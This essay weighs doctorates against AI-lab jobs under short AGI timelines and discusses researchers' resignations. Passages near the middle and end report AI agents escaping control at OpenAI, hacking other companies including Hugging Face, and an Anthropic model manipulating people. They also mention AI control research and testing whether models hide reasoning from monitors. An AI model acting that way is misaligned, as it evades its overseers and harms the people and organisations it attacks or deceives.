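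In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, Alex Lawsen (2023), then a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours, estimated how much of a career's value would remain if it started six years late. He used a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus. Its median date for AGI was July 2027, but it gave a 41% chance that AGI would come after January 2029, six years from when he was writing. He set aside the forecast's 9% chance that AGI by the site's definition already existed. He also assumed that work done after AGI is worthless, though he thought this very unlikely. On these assumptions, the late start would preserve 41/91, or 45%, of the career's value, so the delay would be worthwhile if it made the person a little more than twice as effective.

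Forecasts made in 2026 imply very different thresholds for how much more effective a PhD must make someone to be worthwhile. Ord gave a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, so a five-year doctorate has to make someone only 1.25 times as effective. Clark gave a 60% chance that AI will be able to train its own successor by the end of 2028. If human research stopped mattering once AI could do that, which Clark doesn't claim, a student who graduates in 2031 would have to become at least 2.5 times as effective.

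But Lawsen thinks it is badly wrong to count a doctorate as pure delay. American students may spend a year or two mostly in classes, but after that a doctorate resembles an entry-level research job. He mentions Alex Turner's thesis and a paper Collin Burns wrote in his second year as student work that was clearly valuable.

A simple model shows how much difference this makes. Let *s* be the probability that AGI has not arrived by graduation. Let *w* and *g* be the values of a year's work during and after the doctorate, as multiples of the value of a year in the job the student would otherwise take. The model assumes that only work before AGI counts and that AGI is equally likely to arrive in each year if it hasn't already. A share *s* of the student's expected working time before AGI then falls after graduation and the rest during the doctorate, so the doctorate is better when *w*(1 − *s*)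 + *gs* is greater than 1. The table gives the smallest *g* that makes the doctorate worthwhile.

| Chance that AGI has not arrived by graduation | No useful work during the PhD | Half as useful as the job | 80% as useful as the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 25% | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

If AGI has an even chance of arriving before she graduates, a student who does nothing useful during her PhD must come out twice as good as she would have been in the job. If her thesis work is nearly as useful as the job, a 20% improvement is enough. She can make that more likely by choosing a supervisor who will let her work on something that matters in her second year. The model somewhat overstates the case for a doctorate because it treats the job as equally valuable every year. She would improve in the job too, so the relevant comparison is with the researcher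 she would have become there by the time she graduated.

### The dispute over Lawsen's advice

Lawsen concluded that a student should think mostly about personal fit, or how well she suits a particular doctorate. Supervisors differ greatly in how much direction and support they give, and some careers require the degree while others don't. He expected these differences to matter more than any plausible change in the AGI forecast.

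One commenter agreed that fit matters and that nobody should plan for the median date, but said timelines still matter. The commenter argued that if AGI is coming sooner than expected, fewer people should do doctorates, and those who do should be a better fit. Lawsen doubted that the ideal number had changed much. He also thought that deciding what share of a community should do doctorates was usually a poor way to allocate talent.

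Another commenter said Lawsen had understated the urgency by treating a year of work as equally valuable whenever someone did it. The AI safety field was probably growing by more than 40% a year and might still be growing by 10% to 20% when the danger arrived. On those figures, the commenter estimated, a year of work now could be worth three to ten times as much as one a decade later. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so 100 people working for one year achieve much less than 10 people working for ten years.

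This objection is strong enough to reverse some decisions. If the field grows by 10% to 20% a year and the value of a year of a researcher's work falls in proportion, that value will be between 62% and 40% of its present level after five years. A doctorate that made someone three times as effective would then yield only a 1.9-fold or 1.2-fold gain. At even odds of AGI before graduation, neither gain would justify a doctorate that involved no useful work along the way.

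Lawsen replied that people working just before AGI will know much better what it looks like. Lawsen also argued that if most newcomers are junior, experienced researchers who can direct them may become more valuable as the field grows, and that the working years someone gives up for a doctorate are her most junior and probably her least productive. The commenter accepted that some work gains value as AGI approaches, and had already granted that moving a median AGI forecast from 25 years away to 20 would hardly affect the decision. They still disagreed about people who think AGI is quite likely within ten years.

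People considering a PhD have to weigh fit and timelines together. If a student has a 25% chance of graduating before AGI, and her doctoral research is half as useful as the job she could take instead, the doctorate would have to make her 2.5 times as effective to break even. An ordinary doctorate probably won't do that, though an unusually good match might. Lawsen thought that very short timelines made a doctorate look worse if it was only for building skills, and that anyone who hadn't checked whether they could go straight into the work was probably making a mistake.

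### What people learn in a doctorate

Whether someone can learn faster outside a university depends on what they want to learn. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, 2024) presents Adam Gleave's view that a doctorate is usually the best training for a research lead, someone who generates research ideas, picks the promising ones and decides what to do about the results. He doesn't recommend it for most other jobs in AI safety. Someone who wants to excel at building and running experiments will learn faster as an engineer on a strong team.

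Gleave's reasoning is mainly about feedback. A beginner may need six months to find out whether one idea works. An experienced supervisor can often judge the idea immediately, so the beginner can get a lesson every week and learn the supervisor's reasons as well. At companies, managers often decide what to study, so engineers get little practice in choosing. Nonprofits tend to have fixed agendas too, and their staff may be too junior to teach. Independent researchers can choose freely, but they seldom get the hour of mentoring every other week that Gleave considers the minimum for most people.

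He estimates that becoming a research lead typically takes about five years, and admits that this looks unattractive to someone who expects transformative AI within five. But he doesn't think the alternatives are quicker. If he is right, an aspiring research lead who skips the doctorate saves no time and gets worse teaching.

One reader objected that many doctoral programmes teach bad habits, including obscure writing and weak inference, and sometimes give students reasons to commit fraud. The reader thought almost any other job would be better preparation unless the supervisor was honest and good at research. Gleave agreed that students should avoid research groups with these problems and question a supervisor's current students before accepting a place. He still thought ordinary programmes drill students in basic practices, such as comparing a method with a baseline and repeating a run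 with different random seeds. He often finds these missing from safety research by people who have neither done a doctorate nor worked closely with an experienced researcher. He conceded that universities may admit people who would have become good researchers anyway, which weakens the evidence from successful graduates.

A second discussion under his post concerned the meaning of "within ten years". One reader pointed out that if there is a 50% chance of AGI in the next ten years, it could still come next year, so a student can't count on five years of study followed by five of research. Another replied that research need not be useful in every possible future, and that tripling its quality could justify halving the time available for it. In the model above, a 50% chance within ten years leaves a 71% chance of finishing a five-year doctorate before AGI, so even a student who does nothing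 useful before graduating needs to become only 1.4 times as effective. A threefold improvement would be more than enough in that case, but not if AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in any given two and a half years, unless her thesis work was useful too.

AI is also changing which skills are scarce. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an Anthropic researcher who helped originate the diffusion models behind many image generators, discussed this in a talk at Stanford in June 2026. In 虎嗅网's *Anthropic科学家：若AGI三年内到来，传统学术职业规划面临重构* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the talk, he says that he hardly writes code any more and seldom reads it. He compares Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to a very hard-working graduate student whose research intuition and judgement are still clearly lacking. That favours the doctorate for now, because Gleave thinks supervisors are best at teaching research judgement, while companies are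 best at teaching coding, which AI has largely taken over. But a student who starts in 2027 will keep that advantage only if AI's judgement stays poor until after 2031.

Sohl-Dickstein tells students to let AI criticise their papers but never to let it write the first draft, because people work out what they think by writing. A student who ignored this advice could finish a doctorate quickly but miss much of what it was meant to teach.

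University groups usually have much less computing power than companies, and Lawsen argues that this is a bigger concern if timelines are short. AGI is more likely to come soon if companies can reach it by scaling up today's most advanced systems, which are the ones academics find hardest to study. Students can still do good work on benchmarks, theory and the inner workings of smaller models.

### Complaints that don't depend on AGI

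Much of the usual advice against doctorates does not depend on AGI being near. Students often work alone for months before getting feedback on a project. Professors need publications and grants, which can pull research away from important problems, and many papers have no effect outside universities. Gleave, who enjoyed his own doctorate, calls the mental health of graduate students "notoriously bad", but adds that independent researchers and staff at some safety nonprofits may be no better off.

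Academic jobs are also scarce. The California Tech's *The Myths of Graduate School* (2026) points out that a single professor may train 10 to 20 doctoral students over a career, while universities are not growing nearly that fast. It also criticises programmes for rarely preparing students for industry, where graduates often have to learn different techniques from scratch.

Of the common complaints about PhDs, only their length clearly becomes a bigger problem as AGI gets closer. A student who leaves because she is miserable and nobody reads her papers has good reasons, but she did not base her choice on AGI timelines, even if she expects AGI in 2029. Quitting feels like failure, but it would have been easier if, before enrolling, she had set a date to review whether to stay.

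### When early AGI is a reason to enrol

Someone who thinks AGI may come very soon can also use that belief to argue for doing a PhD. For example, the student in the previous section who had no research experience would achieve little by 2028 whichever option he took, so he would lose almost nothing by preparing for AGI to arrive later.

One undergraduate asked for advice in a post titled *How do I plan my life*. The student was due to graduate in 2028, could not get a doctorate before 2031 and was seriously considering dropping out. The post cites a prediction market that gave AGI a 48% chance of arriving before 2028. By that estimate, AGI was slightly more likely to arrive later, and dropping out without a job would have been poor preparation for that. The student also doubted that they could become a brilliant AI researcher, so they had little to gain by leaving even if AGI came early.

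The argument works only if the student has little to offer now and her efforts would still matter in the later scenarios. Kidd's readers warned that beginners often underestimate what they could already do. The commenter who pressed Lawsen about urgency doubted that her efforts would matter as much then, and suggested that if short, medium and long timelines were equally likely, the safety community might put 70% of its effort into the short ones and 15% into each of the others. That would still let some beginners train, but fewer.

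Even when the argument succeeds, it supports training in general rather than a doctorate in particular. A two-year research job would prepare a researcher for AGI in 2030, while a doctorate begun in 2026 would still be unfinished. The doctorate does have one advantage for the safety field. If an applicant turns down a job at a safety organisation, it will probably hire another safety researcher, whereas a university might give a declined PhD place to someone with no interest in safety.

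### The student who expected AGI in three years

A conversation with a graduate student prompted Sohl-Dickstein's (2025) talk *Advice for a (young) investigator*, first given in August 2025. The student said he expected AGI in about three years, but also said he would finish his doctorate in another couple of years, get a postdoc and then look for a faculty job. Sohl-Dickstein objected to this "split system", in which people believe in AGI over beers and forget about it when they plan their lives.

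The student's plan is more consistent than it sounds. By his own estimates, he would graduate about a year before AGI. If three years was his median, there was also about a 50% chance that AGI would take longer. If his thesis work is half as useful as a job, the earlier model with that median implies that he should finish if the last two years and the degree would make him at least 1.3 times as effective. A new student with the same forecast and a five-year doctorate ahead would need to become about 2.1 times as effective, so the forecast can justify not starting a doctorate without justifying leaving one that is nearly done.

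The plans for a postdoc and a faculty job are harder to defend, since most of their benefit would come after the date when he expected AGI. But he might have meant them only as a fallback in case AGI came later. Sohl-Dickstein said that universities may still have tenured professors for centuries, though he thought their purpose would have to change if a machine had better new ideas than they did. In his slides, he advises people who stay in academia to do something they can do only there, and to ask whether they would choose differently if this were their last job.

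He also argued that AGI changes how much risk people should take. Many choose a path they find less exciting because it seems more secure. If AGI may disrupt every path, he said, then every path carries some minimum risk, and these people are mostly giving up reward. He advised them to pursue whatever has the greatest upside.

A risk that affects every path equally doesn't support this conclusion. Suppose an academic path offers a 90% chance of a career worth 5, and a start-up offers a 40% chance of one worth 10. The academic path has the higher expected value, 4.5 to 4. A 50% chance that AGI ruins both would lower these figures to 2.25 and 2, leaving the academic path ahead. The order changes only if AGI does more damage to one path than the other. Tenure may be ten years away, while a start-up might succeed in two. If the start-up would succeed or fail before AGI arrives, its expected value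 stays at 4, compared with 2.25 for the academic path. Sohl-Dickstein's argument therefore gives students a reason to prefer early rewards, but a daring project that takes ten years would be as exposed to AGI as the professorship.

He works for a company that recruits from audiences like his, and he told one neuroscientist that his suggestion to study AI models was partly selfish. But his forecasts have held up well. In 2025 he thought it quite likely that AI would solve open problems in mathematics within about six months, and by the June 2026 talk it had begun to solve some of the problems Paul Erdős left open. He also told the 2025 audience that demand for the best people would soar, then fall to almost nothing. A student close to graduating might do very well out of the surge in demand, while one who had just enrolled might miss it.

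### Researchers who left and one who enrolled

People often leave universities for AI companies for reasons that don't depend on their views about AGI. Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the University of Chicago's computer science department, told Fore about a doctoral student with no professional experience who left for a "high six-figure" offer from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Nothing in Hoffmann's account suggests that the student's decision depended on when they expected AGI.

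*My infant year as an AI researcher* (2025) is by a physicist who gave up a postdoc at Berkeley to join Anthropic, then moved to Google DeepMind in September 2025. The main reason given for leaving was to find a field with more opportunities for young people, which would have applied even if AGI were decades away.

Others have chosen to start a PhD. In *Why a PhD in AI Now?* (2026), a product owner and software developer explains why he left a comfortable job for a doctorate at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. A friend had warned him that he was ten years late and might graduate into an "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest. He agreed that the industry was heading for a major correction, but he wanted to study how people can work with AI without losing their independence and intellectual rigour, and he thought that question would still matter afterwards. He doesn't mention a date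 for AGI, and his reasons would apply equally if it were decades away.

An old plan can sometimes show what a person would have done with a later forecast. In *Why I take short timelines seriously*, NicholasKees (2024) recalls citing for years a survey that put the median date for AGI between 2045 and 2050, and imagining a career in AI safety that included a doctorate. When the post was written, Kees had a master's degree and had worked in AI alignment for about a year and a half. This is close to the comparison the 2060 test requires, although Kees, like Todd, was looking back after both the forecast and the field had changed.

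### Undergraduates who think about leaving

Some undergraduates face a similar decision about whether to finish their degree. In *College life with short AGI timelines*, a recent Harvard graduate writes that their median forecast for AGI fell from 20 years away at the start of their degree to 3 years away in their final year, and has since risen to 5. They would probably have dropped out by their third year to work on AI safety or train for it, but as an international student they needed the degree to stay in the United States.

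The forecast affected almost everything else about the degree. The writer reasoned that difficult courses make sense for someone with a 40-year career ahead, who has decades to use the knowledge, but that in a career of less than ten years each one takes up whole percentage points of the remaining productive time. The writer therefore avoided nearly all time-consuming courses except obviously useful ones, such as linear algebra, and designed a special major that freed hundreds of hours for AI safety. In hindsight this went slightly too far, since the writer's current job requires more statistics.

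By the counterfactual test, expectations about AGI shaped the writer's choice of courses and major, because the writer says that a longer career would have justified different ones. They did not determine the decision to stay, because the visa would have required the degree regardless of when AGI was expected.

The writer estimates that about 10 students in Boston, where Harvard and MIT are the main centres of this community, have left or taken leave over three years because of AGI. The writer knew this community well but might have missed students outside it. Nobody outside the community can tell how many of these students were at each university, were undergraduates, had jobs waiting or have gone back. More than 100 Boston students were considering work in AI safety, so leaving seems to have been unusual even among people who took AGI seriously.

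When friends asked whether they should drop out, the writer replied, "Drop out to do what?" The writer considered a full-time job in AI safety a good answer, but thought friends who planned to study alone and look for work were better off staying at university while they applied, to avoid a gap in their CVs.

In late 2026, an undergraduate in Atlanta was still undecided about dropping out. *Arguments for and against me dropping out* lists short timelines as one of four main reasons to leave, along with teaching quality, the student's ability compared with others, and the time classes take from AI safety projects. Maturity and existing responsibilities are among the reasons to stay. The student also worries about rushing into short-term work without understanding the field's hardest questions.

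It isn't clear that short timelines would be the student's reason for leaving. The student calls the belief in them "pretty unprincipled", and would find the classes just as dull and the projects just as absorbing if AGI were due in 2060. But the decision might then not be urgent, and there might be no reason to make it before 2027. By the student's estimate, effort on coursework had fallen from about 65% of their maximum in the first semester to 40% in the second, and would be around 10% to 15% if they stayed. Leaving would therefore free less time than it seems, and the student would learn less by staying than people normally do from a degree. One commenter suggested switching to an easier major instead, which would keep the degree as insurance against AGI coming late.

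### Routes that replace a doctorate

AI companies used to place more weight on the degree. In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Leike, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, recommends a doctorate in machine learning because the field most lacked people with one or equivalent experience. Anthropic now runs a fellowship that doesn't require a doctorate, published papers or previous experience in machine learning. Applicants mainly need to program well in Python, according to *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (USC Viterbi, 2026). Fellows starting in January 2027 can choose tracks in AI safety, security, computing systems, reinforcement learning or economics and policy.

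Anthropic's fellowship lasts four months and provides close mentoring and about $15,000 a month for computing, so fellows get some of what university groups lack. More than 35% of past fellows have joined the company full-time to work on AI safety. Anthropic advertises that 25% to 50% of fellows in earlier groups received an offer, but it does not guarantee one. At least half of each group therefore had to find something else, although the company says it has helped many of them continue safety work at other organisations.

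Gleave thinks the purpose of a doctorate is to give people years of practice at having ideas and finding out which ones fail, and the four-month fellowship is too short to replace that. Anthropic says it cares much more about whether applicants can do research than about their credentials, so the fellowship probably suits people who have already learned a good deal elsewhere. MATS, where Kidd worked, and Astra are similar programmes. The Harvard graduate considered a place in either a good enough reason to leave university.

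Companies' requirements for permanent research posts may also differ from fellowship rules. In 2024, Gleave thought that most research leads at industry labs had doctorates. Chris Olah and Neel Nanda are well-known exceptions who have led research into the inner workings of AI models at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, respectively. A company may hire someone without a doctorate who can show strong work, but an unusually talented person's success is weak evidence of other people's chances. Professors still need the degree, and it can help people who want to advise governments.

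International students may have fewer alternatives to a PhD. Anthropic's fellows must already have permission to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, or get it themselves. A PhD place usually comes with a student visa and several years of funding, so for someone in the Harvard graduate's position, skipping it could mean leaving the country.

People who skip a PhD may also miss its benefits later. An independent safety researcher who replied to Lawsen had avoided one largely because industry paid better. The researcher still thought the decision worthwhile, but had found it hard to learn rigour, publish papers and gain credibility without academic colleagues. Gleave suggests that people who want to lead research can spend a year or two at a company or research group before a PhD, provided they can publish there and get a strong reference. They should expect a large pay cut when they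 enrol, so he advises them to keep to a fairly strict budget beforehand.

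## Joining or leaving a frontier lab

For someone who gives up a doctorate because AGI is near, the obvious alternative is a job at a frontier lab. Some people go further and say that a frontier lab is the only place that matters. That claim combines four others:

1. One of today's leading companies will build AGI.
2. People inside that company will make the decisive choices about it.
3. The company won't adopt outsiders' findings in time.
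4. One employee can affect the result.

A researcher can ignore every other employer only if all four are true. If any is false, a lab may still be the best place for her, but she has to compare it with the alternatives.

In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, a podcast episode from May 2026, the host Nathan Labenz put a more modest version of the argument to Todd. This version, which doesn't assume that outsiders are useless, is one Labenz called the "people on the inside" argument and thought came from Redwood Research. The argument is that companies will build AGI unless governments agree on something like a treaty, and that a few employees who care about safety could then take important actions at critical moments. Todd saw some merit in this because the easiest safety measures may achieve the most. A handful of insiders who got a company to adopt the first few measures might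 reduce the risk a lot, even if the company still fell far short of what it ought to do. They could also raise the alarm if something went badly wrong.

### How the argument depends on the date

If AGI arrives in 2028, one of today's leading labs will almost certainly build it, because a new company would have only about two years to raise money, buy chips and hire researchers. Over longer periods the leaders change. A student trying in 2014 to predict which labs would matter could not have named OpenAI or Anthropic, because neither existed yet. Anthropic's founders were OpenAI safety researchers who left over the company's direction, according to The Decoder.

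Todd gave a reason why it could matter more which company is ahead once AI automates AI research. Suppose the abilities of each company's AI double every six months, by some measure, and one company is two months ahead. Its AI is then about 26% better than its rival's. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month, the same two-month lead makes its AI four times as good. Someone who expects this soon has a reason to be at the leading company beforehand, though she has to guess which company that will be.

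People inside the companies will probably make the decisive choices if AGI comes before governments act. American federal law doesn't regulate AI models (The Korea Times, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to suspend AI development until the country has a federal regulator. Congress may well not pass it before 2028, but it will have many more chances to pass a similar bill by 2040.

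More time before AGI also helps outsiders get their findings adopted. Todd said that a safety idea achieves little until somebody works out the details of putting it into a product, which people inside the company are best placed to do. Labenz added that new kinds of misbehaviour can appear suddenly in a new generation of models. If a lab uses a model internally for months before releasing it, outsiders may learn of a problem too late to help. Outsiders have a much better chance of helping if ten more generations are still to come than if only two are.

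Longer timelines don't necessarily reduce one employee's influence. If AGI arrives in 2028, a junior researcher who joins a lab in early 2027 will have little time to win her managers' trust before then. If it takes ten years, she could become senior enough for her opinion to count, provided she stays that long.

### What an insider adds

A researcher can join only one lab at a time, but any lab can use a method that an outsider publishes. Suppose she could invent the same safety method in either place. Let *p* be the chance that her lab builds AGI first, and *q* the chance that a lab adopts a method developed elsewhere before it builds AGI. If her lab always uses her work and lets her publish it, the chance that her method is used in the first AGI is *p* + (1 − *p*)*q*. If she works outside the labs, the chance is *q*. The values below are invented.

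| AGI arrives in | *p* | *q* | Insider who can publish | Insider who can't publish | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2040 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

If AGI comes in 2028, an insider who can publish is more than twice as likely as an outsider to see her method used. If it comes in 2040, she has almost no advantage. An insider whose lab keeps her work secret still does better than the outsider if AGI comes in 2028, but much worse if it comes in 2040. A job applicant with long timelines should therefore care a good deal about whether the lab would let her publish.

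The table overstates what insiders can achieve, because it assumes that their own lab always listens to them. It also overstates how much outsiders can do, since some methods can only be invented with access to a lab's newest models. Labenz thought such access mattered more for alignment than for interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Researchers still understand so little about how models work that they can make progress on freely available ones, but aligning the best of those is probably quite different from aligning a frontier model.

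### What outsiders have done

Todd considers the labs some of the best places in the world for technical safety research, but he also says Redwood Research, an outside group, has done excellent work. Redwood helped pioneer AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing serious harm even if they are misaligned, and it collaborated with Anthropic on research into deceptive models. So at least one lab has taken up outsiders' ideas within a few years.

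Researchers also take methods with them when they move between labs. Noam Shazeer, whose work underpinned the generative AI boom, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI in June 2026, according to The Information. An employee who gives one company a technical lead can't count on that lead lasting, and safety techniques may spread the same way.

Events in the summer of 2026 support arguments both for working inside a frontier lab and for working outside one. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), prominent critics of the labs, wrote in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI agents began breaking loose within OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI gave only a partial account, at the end of July. In August, a METR investigation revealed that the events had been much worse than the first announcements implied. Britain's AI Security Institute reported on a similar incident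 in which an Anthropic model manipulated people. Employees could have known about the problem months before the public did, but without outside investigators the public might never have learned how serious it was.

Pressure after the incidents led OpenAI to stop training its latest models for two weeks in August and resume under tighter controls. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026), on 28 August the company began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

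Lab staff have asked outsiders to do more, for example in their July statement on managing the speed of AI development. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who think they can't safely slow the race on their own and want governments, rivals and other institutions to impose restraint. If they are right, people inside a single lab don't control the most important decision, how fast to go. But governments might have paid less attention to the same request from people outside the labs.

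Groups outside the frontier labs can also be shorter of staff than the labs are. Todd said that METR had about 20 useful projects it wanted to do but the capacity for only two or three, mainly because it lacked engineers. An engineer who joined METR could therefore do work that would otherwise not get done, while at a famous company with many good applicants she might do the work only slightly better than the person who would have been hired instead.

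### Speeding up what one fears

In Todd's view, the main argument against joining a lab is that the new employee may speed up AI development and bring the danger closer. He estimates that 1,000 to 2,000 people work full-time on the risk of losing control of AI, while 100,000 to a million work on making it more capable, depending on where the boundary is drawn. One more person adds 0.05% to 0.1% to the safety effort but at most 0.001% to the industry. But a frontier lab's core researchers are a far smaller group, so this comparison understates how much one of them can accelerate progress.

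Many employees answer the concern that they speed up AI by saying that somebody else would take the job if they didn't. That may well be true, but being replaceable reduces the good they can do as well as the harm. An employee can consistently claim both that she is easy to replace and that her presence could decide the outcome only if she would do something her replacement wouldn't. A safety researcher, for instance, might refuse to approve a dangerous release. Someone whose job is to improve training methods needs to explain what she would do differently and when she would get the chance.

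The companies reason much as these employees do. In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its safety policy a pledge to halt development if it couldn't control the risks. It argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry. Employees who accept that argument can keep building for as long as they believe a rival would be worse.

Todd thinks most disagreement about working at labs comes from different estimates of how likely an AI catastrophe is. People who expect AGI at the same time can still disagree about that risk. Those who consider a catastrophe very likely and alignment research hopeless tend to want an indefinite pause, which an extra lab employee doesn't help bring about. Those who think nobody can stop AI but humanity will probably survive it see more value in improving the odds from inside a lab.

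### Wealth, prestige and being close to events

Richard Ngo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, argued in June 2026 that wealth and prestige often explain people's decisions to join labs better than impact does. Todd made the point more gently, saying it was "very convenient" to conclude that the most impactful job is at a famous, fast-growing, high-paying company. He advised people who reach that conclusion to question their motives.

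If people chose jobs purely for impact, more of them should go where an extra worker makes the most difference. METR was struggling to find engineers in May 2026. The Information reported that in July, a line of young PhDs consistently surrounded OpenAI's booth at a machine-learning conference in Seoul. The contrast fits Ngo's argument, but many people in the line may never have claimed to be looking for impact, and good engineers who do care about impact may honestly disagree about where they would have the most.

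A belief isn't false just because someone gains from it. A researcher who joined mainly for the salary may still do excellent safety work. Her motives matter more when she later faces a costly decision, such as whether to object to a release before her shares vest. Researchers' motives also affect how much an observer should infer from the number of thoughtful people who have joined. If pay and status would have persuaded most of them anyway, their agreement that labs are the right place to work is weak evidence.

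Todd asks for a concrete strategy. A person who wants to join should be able to say what she will do and why she can't do it elsewhere. For example, she could plan to test whether the lab's unreleased models hide their reasoning from the software that monitors them, which outsiders can't do because they have no access to those models. A plan to "be in the room" is too vague unless she can say which meetings she would attend and what she would say in them.

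Some employees seem to stay at a lab for reassurance rather than money, status or influence. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who has left two labs, said that staying at one is a way of coping with powerlessness, because employees can at least watch the next model being trained and feel involved in it, which can make them feel a little safer. His remark appears in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese account of interviews that New York magazine published in October 2026. Someone with this motive would be more reluctant to leave as AGI approached, even if they had no effect on it.

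According to the same account, the former employees already knew about the risks and even joined because they knew. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, described the reasoning he had often heard. The company would gain a great deal of power and credibility, then use them to do good, for example by promoting sound regulation. He calls this "moral debt". The company takes risks now and promises to make up for them later, but it can always put that off as long as it has competitors.

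### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon's case shows how the forecast that draws some people into a lab can drive others out. Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton with a background in mathematics, joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved in 2026 to Anthropic, which he considered more cautious. At both companies he did capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data.

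He resigned on 8 September 2026 and explained why in seven posts on X. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprinted them in full. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence and can improve itself. He also said that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives who sounded calm in the press were frightened in private.

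He thought many people at OpenAI had not fully grasped what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they believed nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first. He considered this a "hubristic gamble" that a private company had no right to take. In his view, rushing to solve alignment would make sense only if one was extraordinarily confident that there was no better way.

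He thought there might be one. OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, that summer, and the attack had made it more realistic for American labs to agree to slow down. Preventing a global race might require a measure as drastic as a temporary ban on making models more capable. He ended by asking other lab researchers whether they should stay quiet because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions.

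In the New York interview, as 不懂经 recounts it, he also described how he came to the decision. When he started at OpenAI, the work felt much like other mathematical research, and he could leave the philosophical and strategic questions to others. By the time he left Anthropic, he was considering what the next models were likely to do and thought he might be afraid of them, or of the generation after. Researchers still had to supply the ideas and supervise the AI's work, but he expected that a later model might have equally good ideas, so that a person could tell it to do good research and leave it to run.

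A conversation with Anthropic's head of research about the coming year led Coxon to decide to resign. He had assumed that all of society would take superintelligence seriously as it came close, but some of those involved no longer expected government regulation to arrive in time and had even less hope of international cooperation. He didn't want to take part and would probably tell everyone, but he had no idea what he would do after resigning.

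By the 2060 test, his resignation looks timeline-driven. He had done this kind of work for three years and stopped when he came to fear the next model or two. His other complaint also depends on the date, because if he and his colleagues had expected AGI in 2060, nobody would have had reason to give up on regulation, and no private company would have been about to take the gamble he objected to. But the forecast wasn't enough by itself, since he might have stayed despite it if Anthropic had planned to wait for an international agreement.

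His financial choices make his explanation more credible. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares vested. He kept his OpenAI shares, so he still had a financial interest in the industry. Critics quoted by paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post about the affair, said he was at Anthropic for only six weeks. By either figure, he knew OpenAI far better than Anthropic when he left.

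He also told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners later. The Korea Times reports that he considered Anthropic's efforts genuine but believed no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. His resignation is therefore evidence of what an informed employee expected, not of misconduct he witnessed. Ian Krietzberg, a journalist at Puck News, similarly said in Fortune (2026) that Coxon was not really blowing the whistle, since he had revealed nothing about either company's practices that wasn't already public.

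### The colleague who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. He considered the danger from current models low.

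Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reads the exchange as two people judging the same argument differently. Both men think the risk is real and know that a company that stops alone may hand the lead to someone less worried. Hubinger considered this a good enough reason to keep working at Anthropic, but Coxon did not.

Their jobs also differed, which may explain their choices as much as their judgement of the argument does. Hubinger works on the problem that both consider unsolved. If he left, Anthropic would still be building the models, with one fewer experienced person working on that problem. Coxon worked on making the models more powerful, so by leaving he stopped contributing to something he thought dangerous. Each could have accepted the other's view of the race and still made the choice he did. A harder case would be an alignment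 researcher who thinks her work mainly reassures the public while her company races ahead, or a pretraining researcher who is winning an internal argument for delay.

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that the more senior the employee, the more concerned they were. He said that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. If Marks is right about seniority, the people with the most power to slow down are also the most worried, and they haven't stopped. They may feel unable to stop because of competition, as he suggests, or they may find it easier to admit the danger than to give up their position. Either explanation should discourage a newcomer who hopes to change the company by becoming senior.

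According to paddo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The day before, he had published an essay calling for the industry to pace its progress, which he said did not mean halting training. They agreed about much of the problem, but Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban, while Amodei still wanted Anthropic to keep building.

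Leaving also gave Coxon influence that he had not had as a junior employee. His first post drew 169 million views within five days. paddo attributes this mainly to Hubinger and others, whose public agreement made his claim closer to an admission by the company. If that is right, Coxon's departure had its effect partly because people who shared his fears had stayed. Fortune (2026) gives more weight to the public's greater readiness to hear the warning, since more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023. Jan Leike's resignation post from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million. Researchers who resign in order to be heard will probably reach an audience closer in size to Leike's or Sharma's than to Coxon's.

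### Fear, distrust and other reasons for leaving

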